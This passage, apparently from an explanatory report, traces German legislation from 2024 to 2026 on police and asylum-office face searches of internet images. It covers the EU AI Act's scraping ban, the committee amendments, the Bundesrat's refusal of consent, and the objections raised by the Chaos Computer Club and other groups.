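The act separately bans law enforcement from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions that member states may put into law. This ban would probably not have stopped the search in the 2024 bills. Schindler points out that "publicly accessible spaces" means physical places, and the coalition had also excluded live streams and webcam pictures. He would have judged a search of live webcam footage from a station differently.

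The alliance found two gaps in that exclusion. It did not mention live audio, which Specht-Riemenschneider took for a drafting mistake. The bill also did not define when a live recording stops being live. Video platforms often make a stream available as a file shortly after it ends, so police could wait for the file and learn much the same from it. Schindler agreed that the boundary is fluid and thought the number of people affected mattered more than the delay.

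The act allows identification after the fact under certain conditions. If the search uses AI but falls outside the scraping ban, the act classifies the system as high-risk. Police must obtain authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they first identify a suspect. They must not use the system without a connection to a crime, or take a decision with adverse legal effects based only on its output. They must also document each use.

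In the stairwell case, the exception would apply because police are trying to identify a suspect for the first time, but § 98d would still have required a court order. In other cases, the bill's three-day limit for confirming an urgent order might have been too long, unless the official's own order counted as authorisation.

The alliance also cited recital 95, part of the act's introductory text, which envisages later identification in a closed set of lawfully acquired video. Public pictures on the internet are not a closed set. A recital can guide a court's interpretation, but it is not itself a rule.

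The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU then postponed them until at least December 2027 through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement does not affect the scraping ban.

### Objections outside the AI Act

German constitutional law requires a precise and proportionate legal basis for such a search, and Schindler found the 2024 police provisions neither precise nor proportionate enough. He considered the interference with fundamental rights serious because the search is secret and prone to error, and could affect internet users worldwide who have given police no reason to look for them. The bill did not settle whether pictures behind a free login count as public, or whether police may download and store what they find. Schindler and Specht-Riemenschneider both wanted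 a shorter list of serious offences, and she objected that police could search for mere witnesses. At the 2026 hearing, Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, rejected the government's view that court rulings on video surveillance and number plates could simply be applied to face search. The EU's police data directive also allows police to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary and with suitable safeguards. The alliance argued that the coalition had not shown this necessity. Schindler only asked the legislature to check whether the search met this standard, and believed lawmakers could write a version compatible with both the constitution and EU law.

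## The amended bill, the Bundesrat vote and the return of the plan

The experts at the Bundestag's September 2024 hearing were cautious or negative about the coalition's proposals, according to heise online's *Security package*. Specht-Riemenschneider warned against creating such intrusive powers in a hurry. She thought the standards for face recognition were so vague that they allowed serious interference with the rights of uninvolved people.

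The coalition then revised both bills. The liberal FDP's parliamentary group presented the revision as a response to the hearing (FDP-Fraktion, 2024), and The Swiss Times described it as a cutback (*German “security package” only accepted in part*, 2024). Interior Minister Faeser insisted that the coalition had not watered anything down.

### What the committee changed

The interior committee adopted the new text on 16 October and set it out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2024). For the police provisions, the main differences were these:

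| | As introduced in September | Committee version of October |
|---|---|---|
| Offences (§§ 10b and 98d) | Wiretap list, § 100a(2) | Shorter list of especially serious offences, § 100b(2) |
| People sought (§ 98d) | Accused persons and others sought in criminal proceedings | Accused persons and victims |
| Who applies to the court | BKA department head or senior Federal Police official; prosecutor under § 98d | President of the BKA or Federal Police, or a deputy; prosecutor under § 98d |
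| Live data | No live streams or webcam pictures | No data of any kind collected in real time |
| Deletion | Immediately, except data with a concrete lead | The same, but outside § 98d the lead must concern the original case |
| Oversight | Data protection authority learns of each search; no evaluation | Also an inspection at least every two years, a government ordinance before first use and a three-year evaluation |

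The higher threshold was a real concession because it tied face searches to § 100b(2), the list of offences for which police may secretly hack into a suspect's computer. But § 10b still did not require the particular offence to be grave. The committee did write that condition into the BKA's new power to analyse police databases, so its omission from § 10b was probably deliberate.

In the stairwell case, police could still have searched for the man, because murder is on both lists. They could no longer have used § 98d to find a woman who had only passed him on the stairs, since she would be a witness rather than a victim. This met one of Specht-Riemenschneider's objections. The judge's order would also have had to name the software and explain the essentials of how it worked.

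The new wording on live data closed the gap for live audio that she had taken for a drafting mistake, but it still did not specify when a recording stops being live. The committee kept BAMF's duty to check matches by eye but did not require such a check in the police provisions.

### The database in the ordinance

In September, the coalition had left open whether police would need a stored collection of faces. The committee version partly addressed this by requiring the government to issue an ordinance on the technical procedure before the first search. The government would have had to consult the data protection commissioner but would not have needed the Bundesrat's consent. If storing the public pictures, videos and recordings was technically necessary, the ordinance would also have had to set the type, extent and duration of storage. For the BKA and the Federal Police, it would have had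 to define whose data they could store.

The coalition evidently expected that police might need a database, which was the club's main technical point, but it did not decide how large the database could be or how long it could last. The bill required police to delete the data collected in a comparison immediately afterwards, but the ordinance would have set separate periods for the stored files. The woman in the holiday photo therefore could not have learned from the statute how long her picture would be kept.

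The coalition set its clearest limits in a resolution that the Bundestag adopted alongside the bill, the *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024). In it, members asked the government to rule out software that builds or expands face or voice databases through untargeted scraping, and noted that the scraping ban would bind the government directly. They also wanted police to search only platforms, domains or other areas of the internet directly connected with the investigation.

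A search of the football club's website would fit this description well, but it is less clear what "directly connected" means for a large social network. If investigators know only that a suspect probably uses Instagram, they could argue that all of Instagram is connected with the case. The coalition also kept its standard example of comparing a photo with Islamic State videos and social media. A resolution is a political request, and a court could not have enforced it like a provision of the bill.

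The rules on outside companies were firmer. The bill itself required companies processing data for the police to be based in the EU or a Schengen-associated state, and it allowed police to send personal data for a search only within that area. So an officer could not have uploaded a suspect's photo to a company in Dubai, where PimEyes is based according to Hamburg's data protection authority. The resolution would also have allowed cooperation with companies headquartered in Israel, but not with American companies such as Clearview AI.

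### The club's verdicts

The club rejected the revised package on 15 October, the day before the committee adopted it. The headline of its post translates as "The biggest disappointment since the start of the traffic-light government". The coalition's nickname came from its parties' colours. The club called the package "cosmetically adapted" and said it still contained dangerous surveillance plans.

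It also published statements by other civil society groups on that page. One of them, the press release *Sogenanntes Sicherheitspaket* (2024) by Chaotikum, a hacker association in Lübeck, was more generous about the details. Chaotikum acknowledged that some of the added safeguards were "very considerable", but considered them patchwork because the powers should not have been up for discussion at all.

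The changes would have mattered more to suspects and witnesses than the club's word "cosmetic" suggests. The shorter list of offences would have ruled out some searches, and the evaluation responded, belatedly, to the complaint that nobody had shown the search was needed. The club was closer to the truth about bystanders, because the statute still did not forbid police to collect their faces in advance, and the resolution asking the government to prevent this was not binding.

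On 18 October, after the Bundestag passed the package, the club declared the coalition "bankrupt" and said its parties had broken their promises and their coalition agreement. The club objected to biometric surveillance as such, so the committee could not have met this objection by raising thresholds.

### Two votes on one day

The Bundestag passed both bills on 18 October 2024. The asylum and internal security bill passed by 361 votes to 290, with nine abstentions, in a roll-call vote, according to *Ampel paukt Paket durch* in Das Parlament, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper. The conservative opposition called the package practically ineffective.

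The committee vote on the police powers bill had divided the parties in an unusual way. The far-right AfD had voted for it with the coalition, while CDU/CSU, the Left and the BSW, a party that had split from the Left, had voted against. Some coalition members also had doubts. Beate Müller-Gemmeke, a Green, announced in a personal statement (Müller-Gemmeke 2024, *Persönliche Erklärung*) that she would vote for the bill against her own conviction, and called the new powers highly problematic for civil rights.

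The same day, the Bundesrat let the asylum and internal security bill pass but refused its consent to the police powers bill. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024) cites Article 73 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which allows the federation to legislate on the BKA's work against international terrorism only with the states' consent. Because the states consent to a law as a whole, their refusal blocked the search powers for ordinary criminal cases as well as the BKA's counter-terrorism powers.

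The states have 69 votes in the Bundesrat, between three and six each, and every state must cast its votes as a block. A law that needs the Bundesrat's consent requires 35 votes in favour. When the parties in a state government disagree, the state usually abstains. An abstention does not count towards the 35, so it has the same effect as a no.

The same rule helped the coalition with the other bill. The Bundesrat could hold that bill up only by calling in the mediation committee, where members of both chambers negotiate a compromise, and that decision also takes 35 votes. Bavaria proposed this but did not get a majority, according to its state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung).

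The Bundesrat's published decision records the refusal but not the vote count. In *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024), the FDP blamed the states led by the CDU and CSU and accused them of failing to live up to their responsibility.

Bavaria's objections had little in common with the club's. Two days before the vote, its justice minister, Georg Eisenreich, said in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Sicherheitspaket der Ampelkoalition* (2024) that the measures were a first step but far from enough. After the vote, Florian Herrmann, another Bavarian minister, called the package an "insecurity package" of weak compromises. He wanted Germany to turn people back at the border, cut benefits for offenders and people required to leave the country, and give security authorities more powers.

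Baden-Württemberg also found the package too weak. In late September, it had joined North Rhine-Westphalia and Schleswig-Holstein in proposing a Bundesrat resolution, *Änderungen im Strafgesetzbuch und in der Strafprozessordnung zur Stärkung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), which called for changes to criminal law and procedure to strengthen the fight against terrorism. The CDU and the Greens governed together in all three states. The conservative CDU/CSU-Fraktion in the Bundestag had made a similar demand in its motion *Ein umfassendes Sicherheitspaket jetzt beschließen* (2024), which set out what it thought the coalition's package lacked.

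The police powers bill was therefore blocked, as the club had wanted, but largely by politicians who wanted broader police powers. The restrictions that the coalition added in October can only have made the bill less attractive to someone like Herrmann. The critics' partial success in the committee may therefore have helped to block the bill, although neither Bavarian minister singled out the face search as too restricted.

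The club's influence on the amendments is harder to judge. The resolution repeated the open letter's warning about scraped databases, which the club had signed, but Specht-Riemenschneider and Schindler had raised the same legal problem before the Bundestag. The committee also shortened the list of offences, as both had asked, whereas the club wanted no biometric surveillance at all.

### BAMF's search becomes law

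The asylum and internal security bill survived, so § 15b of the Asylum Act became law with it on 31 October 2024. BAMF could not start searching until the government issued an ordinance, a condition the committee had also set for the police provisions.

The final version is stricter than the draft of early September. BAMF may not compare an applicant's photo with data collected in real time or use the results for other purposes. It must also ensure that the applicant's country of origin does not learn of the search, because a careless request to a foreign company could reveal the asylum application to a persecuting government. The data protection commissioner must inspect BAMF's searches at least every two years, and an independent research institution is to evaluate the provision over three years, starting in January 2025. That period runs whether or not BAMF is using the search.

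BAMF still does not need a judge's approval or any suspicion of a crime. The committee also did not adopt Specht-Riemenschneider's proposal to make the check by two people part of the provision.

The federal government treated § 15b as existing law in 2026, when it proposed aligning the provision with new police powers. The club had thus failed to stop the one search power that applied to people not suspected of anything.

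### The end of the coalition and a new draft

After the Bundesrat's refusal, the government or the Bundestag could still have called the mediation committee to rescue the police powers bill. But the coalition collapsed on 6 November, 19 days after the vote. It failed over the 2025 budget, according to Das Parlament, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his liberal finance minister, Christian Lindner. Bills that the Bundestag has not enacted lapse at the end of its term, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), so the police powers bill lapsed along with the October safeguards for police searches.

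CDU/CSU and SPD then formed a government in 2025. Before they had concluded their coalition agreement, the club accused them of planning mass surveillance of telecommunications, number plates and biometric data at the same time. It said the plans would affect anyone who posted photos of faces online. RPTU, a German university, reposted the club's statement in English as *CCC demands emergency brake for the surveillance catalog in the coalition agreement*.

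In 2025 the new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, presented his own draft on digital police powers. He belonged to the CSU, whose Bavarian ministers had found the 2024 package too weak. heise online's *Massive criticism of Dobrindt's new edition of the "security package"* reports that the club, D64, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others demanded in an open letter that he stop the draft.

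Other groups published separate statements, which the civil liberties association Humanistische Union collected. Teresa Morrkopf-Widlok, who chairs LOAD, an association for liberal digital policy, called the draft a blank cheque for digital mass surveillance. She would have preferred working data, better networking between authorities and targeted prosecution. Her objection is more practical than the club's because it compares face search with other uses of the same effort.

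By 9 March 2026, the Bundesministerium des Innern had a revised draft, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), with an internet face search for the BKA in a new § 9a. In 2024, the coalition's headings for the corresponding provisions had described the search as a "subsequent" comparison with publicly accessible data, and the committee had added that the data must be "generally" accessible. The ministry's heading omits both words, which suggests that the ministry did not simply take over the committee's text, although a heading does not determine what police may do.

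A more important difference concerns outside companies. The committee had limited data transfers to the EU and Schengen-associated states, whereas AlgorithmWatch warned that the new drafts would let police send photos to companies abroad. The BKA's vice-president later defended the use of PimEyes, which the 2024 committee version would have ruled out.

### The 2026 bills

The cabinet approved the plans in April 2026. They required a judge's order for face searches in criminal proceedings, whereas a prosecutor's order would have been enough under an earlier draft, according to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*. This improved on that draft but only restored a safeguard that the coalition had included from the start in 2024.

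Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig, a Social Democrat, argued that it would be negligent to withhold such tools from the authorities and promised that people, not AI systems, would continue to make the decisions. An alliance of 14 organisations, including the club and AlgorithmWatch, had warned of a shift towards mass surveillance. Human review could help with false matches, because an officer can reject a wrong candidate, but it does not address the objection to collecting faces, which happens before anyone has a decision to make.

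The government also divided its police plans differently from the 2024 coalition. It put the BKA's search for counter-terrorism purposes, again numbered § 39a, into the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren*, which needs the Bundesrat's consent. It put the measures for the BKA and the Federal Police that don't need consent into the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). In its explanation to the Bundesrat, the government calls the BKA's powers as central office for the German police especially important in this second bill (Bundesregierung, 2026).

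In 2024, the Bundesrat stopped all five police provisions with one refusal. Under the new division, the states could reject § 39a and the BKA would still receive its powers as central office. Opponents of the search can therefore rely less on disagreement between the federal government and the states, and have to persuade the Bundestag or, later, a court.

The Bundestag held its first reading in July. The bills were still in committee on 21 September, when the BKA defended buying search results at the expert hearing and several experts raised constitutional objections.

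### Live cameras and Berlin's police law

The Federal Police Act passed in September 2026 is a separate law, so its passage does not mean that the Bundestag has approved internet face search. It concerns the use of live camera images, whereas the face search bills concern pictures on the internet. The government introduced it to modernise an act that dates largely from 1994, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The club's June 2024 arguments about cameras in stations are more relevant to it than the club's later objections to internet face search.

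Some states have their own plans. Berlin's police law contains a power similar to the federal one and faces a legal challenge. In comments on the draft, GFF (2025) objected that the draft did not rule out building a face database in advance or using commercial databases. It considered both incompatible with the AI Act and the right to control one's own data. Like Amnesty International in 2024, it also feared that the search would deter people from demonstrations.
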